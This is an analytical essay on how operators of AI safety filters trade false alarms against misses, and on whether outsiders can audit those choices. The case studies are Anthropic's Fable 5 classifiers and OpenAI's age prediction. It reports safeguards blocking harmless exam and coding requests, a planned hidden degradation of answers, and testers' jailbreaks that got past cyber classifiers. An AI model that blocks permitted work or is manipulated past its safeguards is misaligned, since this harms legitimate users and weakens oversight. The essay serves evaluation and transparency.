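# Publicly declared error-cost asymmetries in AI safety systems and whether outsiders can audit them

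## Two kinds of error, a threshold, and what an outsider would need to see

Companies that run AI models or online platforms use automatic detectors to block material they consider harmful. One detector might check chatbot requests for attempts to get help building weapons, while another scans public posts for hate speech. Each gives a yes-or-no answer and is sometimes wrong. It can stop something harmless, which is a false positive (or false alarm), or let something harmful through, which is a false negative (or miss). For a given detector, reducing one kind of error normally increases the other, so the operator has to decide which to prefer. Many operators announce their preference, typically in words such as "we err on the side of caution." Such an announcement is a declared asymmetry, whether or not it includes a number. An outsider who reads it usually cannot tell whether the system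 behaves as declared.

One rule can produce both errors at once. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its filters then blocked volunteers who were organising to sew masks for medical workers, while scammers' mask advertisements kept running. In the law review article *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) uses the episode to argue that mistakes are inevitable at this scale, and that the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Douek says that platforms already build systems that err "in a preferred direction" but that their claims about the accuracy of automated moderation are unverified, and asks for much more candour about error rates.

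### Counting the errors

Every item is either harmful or harmless, and the system either flags it or lets it pass. The four possible outcomes are: true positives (harmful and flagged), true negatives (harmless and passed), false positives (harmless but flagged), and false negatives (harmful but passed). The last two are errors, and they affect different people. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes false positives as restricting users who broke no rule and false negatives as leaving users unprotected from those who did.

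Four measures summarise the outcomes, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of all harmless items that the system flags.
- **Recall** is the share of all harmful items that the system flags. One minus recall is the miss rate.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all items that are harmful, whatever the system does with them.

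Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless when harm is rare. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) ran a crude keyword filter over 1.7 million news-site comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic. It classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly but missed two thirds of the toxic ones.

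Precision falls when the thing being detected becomes rarer, even if the detector doesn't change. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 interactions, 1,000 of them attacks. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions prevents 900 attacks but interrupts 990 honest interactions, for a precision of 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, the same defence's precision drops to about 8%, and its false-positive rate would have to fall tenfold to bring precision back to 47.4%. Real tools can have even lower precision. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that check citations, about 24 of every 25 entries flagged by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be false alarms if 2% of citations were bad. A flag would raise the probability that a citation is bad only from 2% to about 4%.

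### From costs to a threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the system acts. The scores seldom have an obvious cutoff. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes tests of 11 AI models for risky behaviour in which the threshold was raised in small steps from 0.1 to 0.5. Detection rates fell smoothly as it rose, with no gap between safe and unsafe behaviour to mark a natural threshold. The paper concludes that choosing one "inevitably involves normative judgments about acceptable risk levels".

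Decision theory turns those judgments into a number. Suppose the score is a true probability $p$ that the item is harmful. Write $C_{FP}$ for the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ for the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Letting it pass does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of passing is $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

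$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. At that setting, 99 out of 100 borderline items the system flags are harmless, but flagging them is still right by the operator's own values. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

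The formula can also be used to work out the cost ratio from the threshold. A threshold $t$ implies a cost ratio of $(1-t)/t$, which is the number of false positives the operator would accept to avoid one miss. Doctors use it this way. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

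Inferring an operator's values from a published threshold is complicated because there may be no single cost ratio behind it. Costs vary from item to item, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles this by giving each item its own threshold. Costs also depend on what a flag leads to. A phone call to confirm a bank transfer is a much smaller nuisance than a blocked transfer, so an operator who makes the consequence of a flag milder can lower the threshold without caring any more about misses.

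The other complication is calibration. A score is calibrated if, among all the items scored 20%, about 20% really are harmful. Many scores are not calibrated. For example, a detector might be trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, then used where one request in 10,000 is harmful. By Elkan's rule for changing base rates, and assuming nothing else about the requests has changed, a score of 99% from that detector would then mean a real probability of about 1%. An operator who published "we act at 99%" would seem very reluctant to block anyone, but would actually be treating a miss as about 100 times worse than a false alarm.

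A default cut-off also reveals little about how developers weigh the two errors. Developers of AI safeguard models commonly use 0.5, which would treat the errors as equally bad if the scores were calibrated. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B had their highest F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, at a cut-off of about 0.1. The choice of 0.5 looks more like habit than a judgment that the two errors are equally bad.

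### A million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its operator can run the detector at either of two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 90 |
| Misses | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 1% | about 8% |
| False alarms per miss | 9,999 | about 100 |

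Moving from B to A avoids nine misses and adds about 9,000 false alarms, or about 1,000 false alarms per avoided miss. An operator who knows these figures and picks A must think one miss is at least as bad as 1,000 false alarms, while one who picks B must think it is no worse than that. This ratio, the marginal exchange rate, is the figure to use when inferring the operator's values from that choice.

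The last row of the table is much less informative. Setting A produces 9,999 false alarms and one miss, but an operator could justify choosing it by judging a miss to be only 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The counts depend on how good the detector is and how rare harm is, as well as on what the operator wants. Percentages can mislead in the opposite direction. Setting A's miss rate and false-positive rate are both 1%, which sounds even-handed.

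Lawyers have long confused these two ratios. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many later writers took this to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% sure, since 10/(10 + 1) is about 0.91. That is the right threshold if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but courts using it won't necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent one they convict. According to *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), the 91% standard can lead to any ratio of errors, including more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, depending on how well juries tell guilt from innocence and what share of defendants are guilty.

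The marginal rate also depends on prevalence. On a graph with the false-positive rate along the bottom and recall up the side, settings with the same total cost lie on a straight line. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives its slope as the cost of a false positive times the harmless share of items, divided by the cost of a miss times the harmful share. Between B and A, recall rises by 9 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 0.9, a slope of 10. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, and dividing 9,999 by the slope gives the same exchange rate as before, about 1,000 false positives per miss. If one request in 100 were harmful, the same two settings would imply a rate of about 10. So an outsider who knows both error rates at both settings but not the prevalence could be wrong about the operator's values by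 a factor of a hundred.

### Three changes that look alike from outside

Suppose the operator running setting A announces that false alarms have fallen from 9,999 to about 1,000 per million requests. At least three things could have happened.

The operator may have raised the threshold and moved to setting B, which gives users fewer wrongful blocks but results in nine more misses. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies the same theory to family doctors deciding whom to refer for suspected cancer. It describes the sign of such a change, which is that correct detections and false alarms both fall under a stricter criterion and both rise under a looser one.

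The operator may instead have built a better detector, which still catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but flags fewer harmless ones. The operator's preferences need not have changed. To tell a better detector from a higher threshold, an outsider needs the number of misses before and after the change, but the announcement includes only false alarms.

Or the operator may have changed the scope, the rule for what counts as a violation. If it decides that 9,000 of the requests it used to count as false alarms were violations after all, false alarms fall to 999 and precision rises from 1% to 90%, although the system treats every user exactly as before. Developers routinely do something similar when they test their own products. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an AI safety classifier, the developers reviewed its apparent errors on public benchmarks and judged each one against their own written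 rules. Where they decided that the benchmark's label was wrong, they counted a false positive as a true positive. This is defensible because benchmark labels do contain mistakes, but it makes the error rate depend on who decides the ground truth, the judgement of what each item really was. Here the same people wrote the rules, built the classifier and marked its answers. An operator can also narrow the scope so that the system stops acting on a whole class of items, which outsiders would find very hard to distinguish from a higher threshold.

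Outsiders cannot tell from published totals alone why a platform's removals changed. Wei and colleagues point out that a reported rise in hate speech removals could come from more hate speech, more enforcement or a new policy.

Heavy flagging is also weak evidence of a strong aversion to misses. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists reading chest X-rays for pneumonia. Their model suggests that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a wrong diagnosis, and that less skilled radiologists sensibly respond by diagnosing at a lower threshold. They attribute 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions to skill. An early summary of the work, Chan's *Selection with Skills*, reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had more pneumonia among the patients they had cleared. A safety filter that blocks a great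 deal may likewise be a weak detector whose operator is compensating for it.

### Why misses are harder to see

When a system refuses a harmless request (a false alarm), the user knows about it and can complain, appeal or post a screenshot. Researchers can also send a chatbot a few thousand harmless questions and count the refusals. When the system gives a harmful answer (a miss), often nobody who knows about it has a reason to report it, because the user wanted the answer and nobody else is present in a private conversation.

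The statistics are lopsided as well. To estimate precision, Wei and colleagues note, it is enough to label a random sample of what the system flagged. Recall requires a search through everything it let pass, where violations might be one in 1,000. In the million-request example they are much rarer than that. Setting B leaves 10 harmful requests among about 999,000 that passed. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would find no harmful request at all about nine times out of ten. Under setting A, with one miss in about 990,000, the search is close to hopeless. The better a system is at avoiding misses, the more work it takes to confirm that it does, and usually only the operator holds the pile of passed requests. (Cleverer sampling reduces the work, though it does not provide the access.)

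Sometimes the hidden errors are false positives rather than misses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses settings, such as pre-trial release, where past decisions conceal the true outcome for some cases. If a court keeps a defendant in jail, no one can observe whether release would have been safe, so false positives don't appear in the record. Chatbot filters have a little of this problem too, since after a refusal no one learns what the person would have done with the answer.

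### Declarations, from least to most testable

The weakest kind of declaration gives only a direction, such as "we would rather block something harmless than miss something harmful." Taken literally, it commits the operator only to treating a miss as worse than a false alarm. Both setting A and the more lenient setting B satisfy that. Compared with having no detector, B catches 90 harmful requests and raises about 11 false alarms for each one, so anyone who thinks B is worth running already counts a miss as at least 11 times worse than a false alarm. A miss that comes to light doesn't disprove the declaration, because every detector misses something, and a flood of complaints about false alarms only seems to confirm it. To disprove it, an outsider would have to show that the operator turned down a change that would have added less than one false alarm for each miss it avoided, and the evidence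 for that is inside the company. A comparison such as "stricter than our last version" is somewhat better, provided that both versions are still available to run on the same items.

If an operator publishes a threshold, someone who can see the scores can check whether the system applies it. But the threshold can be converted into a cost ratio only if the scores are calibrated, and it does not determine either error rate. An operator can also replace the detector without changing the threshold.

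An operator that declares a numerical cost ratio states how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm, and its choice of setting can contradict that statement. If it declares that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms but runs A instead of B, it accepts ten times as many additional false alarms per miss avoided as its declared ratio justifies. Showing this requires the error rates at both settings and the prevalence. The ratio of false alarms to misses at one setting is not enough to infer the operator's values. Setting B happens to produce about 100 false alarms per miss, the same as the declared ratio, but an operator that considered a miss as bad as 20 false alarms, or 900, would also choose B from the available settings.

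Measured rates of both errors are the most testable kind of disclosure if they come with the rule that defined a violation, the people who judged the ground truth, and the mix of items in the sample. Someone else can then repeat the measurement and check the result. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* warns that a false-positive rate measured on deliberately tricky harmless cases may be higher than the rate in ordinary traffic. Even good measurements at a single setting don't establish which error the operator prefers to avoid, because they don't show which alternatives the operator passed over. To check that preference, an outsider would need both rates at two or more settings, along with the cost ratio that the operator says guided the choice.

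## Anthropic's Claude Fable 5: safeguards set to block harmless requests

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public, and warned users that its safety filters would block some harmless requests. A small group of security organisations got the same model with some filters lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that without filters, the model's skill at hacking and research biology would give attackers help they couldn't find elsewhere. In the launch post, it said it had "tuned these safeguards conservatively" so that it could release the model quickly, and that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It promised to reduce false positives as fast as it could, but did not say how many harmless requests it was willing to block to stop one harmful one.

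### Classifiers and fallback

The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch a conversation and decide whether the main model may answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second language model. The probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The filter combines the judgements of the probe and the second model to decide whether to block. A request that the probe clears never reaches the second stage, so the probe has to be sensitive, and the second stage can then discard some of its false alarms. Anthropic says in the card that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

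When a filter blocks a request, the user usually still gets an answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to an older, less capable fallback model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the app notifies the user. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal and a reason code unless they have switched fallback on. At launch, the filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). A fourth filter, for requests about building frontier AI models, worked differently and caused a separate dispute.

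Because fallback makes a false positive less harmful to users, the strictness of Fable 5's filters doesn't directly measure how much Anthropic fears misuse. Fallback also doesn't help everyone equally. Someone using the app still gets a good answer, though not as good as Fable 5's, while a developer without fallback gets no answer.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" measures

Anthropic's figure is the share of all sessions in which the safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly, so it is not a false-positive rate. If the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, then fewer than 5% had a false alarm, but readers can infer very little from the figure about how often harmless requests trigger the safeguards.

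If 1,000 sessions each contain 20 harmless requests, a filter could affect 4% of sessions in two ways. It could block every request in 40 sessions that are entirely about biology, which would be a false-positive rate of 4% and leave the people asking about biology unable to use the model at all. Or it could block one request in each of 40 unrelated sessions, which would be a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

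The figure also depends on what people ask. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before the launch and saw it fall back for roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Those tasks aren't typical of ordinary use, just as Anthropic's early sessions aren't typical of how a biology student would use the model.

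Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting downgraded to the older model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

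### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous report from June 2026, describes an outsider's attempt to measure Fable 5's false-positive rate with 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of exam questions for language models. The author took the first 15 test questions in each of eight subjects and sorted the subjects into three groups. Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics had no plausible connection to anything dangerous. High-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine were ordinary coursework close to the filtered subjects. The author expected the filters to target the last two subjects, virology and computer security.

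The author sent each question to the model separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and told it to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script recorded whether an answer or a usage-policy error came back, so nobody had to judge the outcomes. The author also ran the same questions through Opus 4.8 as a control.

| Subject | Fable 5 blocked | Opus 4.8 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
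| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one asking which senses detect chemicals. Opus 4.8, used as a control, answered the same questions through the same tool, so the blocks must come from Fable 5's own filters.

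The overall rate of 36% is much less useful than the rates for each subject, because it depends on which subjects the author picked. It would have been zero with only the first group and 100% with only high-school biology. Neither is an estimate of the rate a typical user would see.

The subject rates are rough too. With 15 questions per subject, one question moves a rate by almost seven percentage points, and the first 15 questions in a file aren't a random sample. The finding the author stresses, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, rests on the four virology questions that got through. If four passes had been distributed at random among the 30 questions in the two subjects, all four would have been in virology about one time in 20.

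The author also warns that the numbers are a snapshot, since Anthropic can retune a filter on its servers without changing the model. The protein question suggests that behaviour could change within days. The test also used only one client, in which a block produced an error message instead of a fallback.

The zero for computer security should be interpreted with particular care. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports complaints from security professionals that the model rejected innocuous work, and one said it wouldn't even read a blog post. Both results can be right. According to the system card, Anthropic weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, which are very different from exam questions.

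The author classified all 120 questions as harmless. That is hard to dispute for exam questions with published answers, but Anthropic's filters sort requests partly by subject, so a block the author counts as an error may be correct under Anthropic's rule. The test also included no harmful requests, so it couldn't measure how often the filters miss them.

### The safeguard that users could not see

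The tester could count blocks because Fable 5 announced them. Anthropic originally planned to limit the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models, without announcing it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original system card passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. To do so, the company might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activations or apply a light form of retraining. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

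*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected objections to the limits from researchers and policy experts. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI safety is an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Understanding AI reported that critics also worried academics could no longer benchmark the model properly.

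Anthropic backed down on the evening of 10 June. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden one "can be targeted more narrowly", which would have let it launch quickly with very few false positives. The company called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

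The argument is plausible. A user who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, and the obvious defence is to block a wide range of similar requests too. If users get no feedback, the developer can block a range closer to the requests it actually wants to stop. Anthropic evidently expected visibility to have a drawback, since its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

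But hiding a safeguard makes each false positive worse. A researcher with a legitimate request would get a deliberately weakened answer, take it for the model's best, and have no reason to appeal or try another model. Outsiders would have had no practical way to check the claim of "very few false positives", because false positives would have been as hard to see as false negatives usually are. The 0.03% figure doesn't help, since it is the share of traffic affected, including requests that Anthropic meant to catch.

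The reversal addressed the secrecy but left in place the restriction, which was the main subject of Howard's and Neyshabur's complaints. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals.

### The suspension and the safety margin

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls after a review. Fable 5 returned the next day.

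Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published that same day, explains how the company sets its cyber classifiers. On a scale from clearly safe to clearly dangerous, Anthropic starts blocking before the point where requests become ambiguous. This blocks some requests that it knows are probably benign, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls the range between where blocking starts and where requests become ambiguous the "safety margin".

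The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier mistakes for slightly safer ones. It also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick the safeguards. A jailbreak that shifts the boundary only a little gives the user access to the mostly harmless requests in the margin, but not to the dangerous ones beyond it.

Anthropic said it had made the margin for Fable 5 "much larger than in any prior launch", knowing that this would block many more benign requests. This lowered the probability of harm at which blocking begins, but Anthropic did not say what that probability is, so outsiders cannot work out how much worse it considers missing a harmful request than blocking a harmless one.

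The comparison with earlier launches is easier to test for anyone with access to an earlier model. The exam questions were a partial test. They showed that the filters on Fable 5 were far stricter than those on Opus 4.8 in biology and chemistry, but they showed no difference in computer security, which is the subject of the June statement. A proper test would send the same coding and debugging jobs to both models.

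Before the relaunch, Anthropic also trained a new classifier to stop the reported bypass. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure for that increase. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported the success rate as "99.9%". A 99% rate would let through ten times as many attempts as a 99.9% rate.

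Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could do the same things. So by its own account, it blocked more innocent programmers to prevent misses that were close to harmless. Given the company's stated view of the harms, this looks like a poor trade. It makes more sense if the model's return depended on satisfying the government. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls because Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. If the model's return did depend on the government, the new setting reflected the government's aversion to misses as well as the company's.

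### What testers found about misses

Several groups tested whether the launch safeguards would let harmful cyber requests through. In the system card, Anthropic reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model tries to build working attacks on known browser flaws. The miss rate of 0.7% counts only runs that were never flagged. The flag came after 27 turns on average, and the figure does not measure how many harmful steps got through before then. The benchmark's purpose is also undisguised.

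Other tests did include attempts to evade the safeguards. Anthropic says that one outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none. In over 1,000 hours, bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more success against the final launch version of the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic published the institute's interim findings in the system card. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of malicious work, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute cautioned that the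 time this took was not a measure of the safeguards' relative strength.

A single miss rate can mislead when people are trying to evade the safeguards. In these tests, the safeguards caught every attempt that used public techniques, but specialists who devised their own techniques got past them within hours.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In an earlier post about working with CAISI and AISI, Anthropic said it had given them several versions of its classifiers, including versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models' release, and that the testers had found a range of vulnerabilities. For Fable 5, Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

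That verdict is given in the company's words and without a number, so it is much less useful to an outsider than AISI's account of what its testers did and how far they got. It also covers only one kind of error, the failure to stop misuse. Safeguards that are extraordinarily strong against misuse can still block many harmless requests.

### When a block counts as an error

In early July Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers were supposed to stop. It sorted requests into four categories:

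- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Anthropic expected to block these until it had better ways to identify trustworthy users.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other available tools can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these but still blocked a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
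- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, log analysis and studying for a certificate. The classifiers should allow these, and any blocks were likely to be false positives.

The list makes the promise much easier to test, because an outsider can now write requests for each category and see which are blocked. It also shows that whether a block counts as an error depends on what the list covers. Penetration testing is on the list, so every block on a professional hired to test a bank's defences may count as a correct decision. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful work in that category can look identical, and that the difference lies in who is doing it and with what authorisation. The classifier can't detect that difference, so the rule covers all penetration testing.

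In the launch post, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would fall back for "most requests" about biology and chemistry, even if this made its safeguards overly broad. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic said it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its reason was that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

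In the same post, Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content and a false negative as a classifier missing in-scope content. If the scope at launch was nearly all of biology, then a blocked question about natural selection was not a false positive, because Anthropic intended to block it. But Anthropic also says it knew the broad block would cause many false positives, which implies that the scope was narrower and the classifier also blocked a very wide margin around it.

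The choice between these readings completely changes the result of the exam-question test. The table below scores the same 120 outcomes under three rules.

| What the filter should block | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| None of the questions | 43 of 120 (36%) | None possible |
| Virology only | 32 of 105 (30%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| All biology, chemistry, medicine and virology | 0 of 60 (0%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |

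The filter is far too strict under the first rule, which the test used. Under the last rule, it has no false positives but is too lax, because it let through 17 questions it should have stopped. The first rule is the right one for judging the burden on users, because nobody could do harm with these questions. The last rule is better for checking whether Anthropic did what it said. The filter blocked 26 of the 30 questions in high-school biology and virology, which fits "almost all" reasonably well.

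Anthropic deserves some credit for calling the blocks on everyday biology false positives when it could have defined the term to exclude them. Its definition still leaves out many harmless requests. After the August update, requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. If all of a vaccine researcher's questions went to the weaker model, Anthropic would not count any of them as false positives.

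### Fewer blocks, from August to November

The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products, in the company's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about what to block and allow, with detailed exceptions for benign uses. It also consulted experts, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

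So both the scope and the detector changed, and Anthropic's diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end. Any of these changes could reduce fallbacks, and the 85% figure doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't measure misses, since switching the classifier off would have reduced fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, and it gives no miss rate for either version.

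Anthropic later applied the 85% figure to a narrower group of requests. In August, the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, Anthropic says that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements can be right only if research questions made up very few of the original fallbacks, or if blocks on those questions also fell sharply. Suppose instead that 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch came from research questions that the filter still blocks. An 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave 15, of which 10 would be research questions and five would be everyday ones. Everyday fallbacks would then have dropped from 90 to five, or by 94%. If blocks on research questions did fall sharply, the safeguards could also be missing more harmful requests.

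The same announcement's cybersecurity figure has a similar problem. Anthropic first says that its newest safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", but later describes the 60% as a fall in *interventions* per session for Claude Code users, which would include correct blocks. Part of the fall came from a change of scope, because Anthropic now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. A request that the old system blocked on purpose and the new one allows on purpose was never a false positive under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic also compares the new safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the ones in use since July, some of the improvement may only undo the extra false alarms that came with the relaunch.

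In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable at hacking. It also says the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Both can be true if the classifier improved or the safeguards' scope shrank enough to outweigh the wider margin. A drop in the number of blocks therefore doesn't show that Anthropic became more tolerant of misses. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

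Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as one model with different safeguards, and invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. This gives some relief to the professionals whom the filters block on purpose. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds, cybersecurity would have accounted for about three quarters of all blocks before the update.

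Users almost certainly met far fewer blocks in November than in June, but the announced cuts can't be combined into a total reduction. The first 60% cut in cybersecurity blocks counts interventions per session in one product, while the second 60% cut counts blocks across three products. The biology cuts, of 85% and then 40%, differ in a similar way. It is still unknown how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

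Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the company reduced false alarms without accepting more misses, either because its classifiers improved or because it stopped blocking requests that were never dangerous. An outsider could check whether false alarms fell by resending the 120 exam questions along with a few hundred ordinary coding tasks. To check whether misses rose, someone whom Anthropic trusts with harmful requests would have to run a fixed set of them against both versions and be free to publish the two miss rates.

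## OpenAI's age prediction: treating uncertain users as minors

Unlike Anthropic's filters, which classify requests, OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, and applies stricter content rules if it predicts that it does. A false positive here is an adult whom the system treats as a minor, and a miss is a minor whom it treats as an adult. (Reports on age checks often swap these labels, so that "false positive" means a minor who passes as an adult.) Before launching the system, OpenAI said it would rather treat an adult as a minor than the reverse.

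### The promise and its changing wording

On 16 September 2025, OpenAI promised in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that if it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, "we'll take the safer route and default to the under-18 experience". Adults would be able to leave the under-18 experience by proving their age. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the reasoning the same day in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). He said that the company might also ask for ID in some countries, and called the loss of privacy for adults "a worthy tradeoff".

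OpenAI repeated the rule almost word for word in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, a post about the document that sets out how its models should behave. The wording was looser by the general rollout on 20 January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) promises "a safer experience" in doubtful cases but does not say that this means the under-18 experience.

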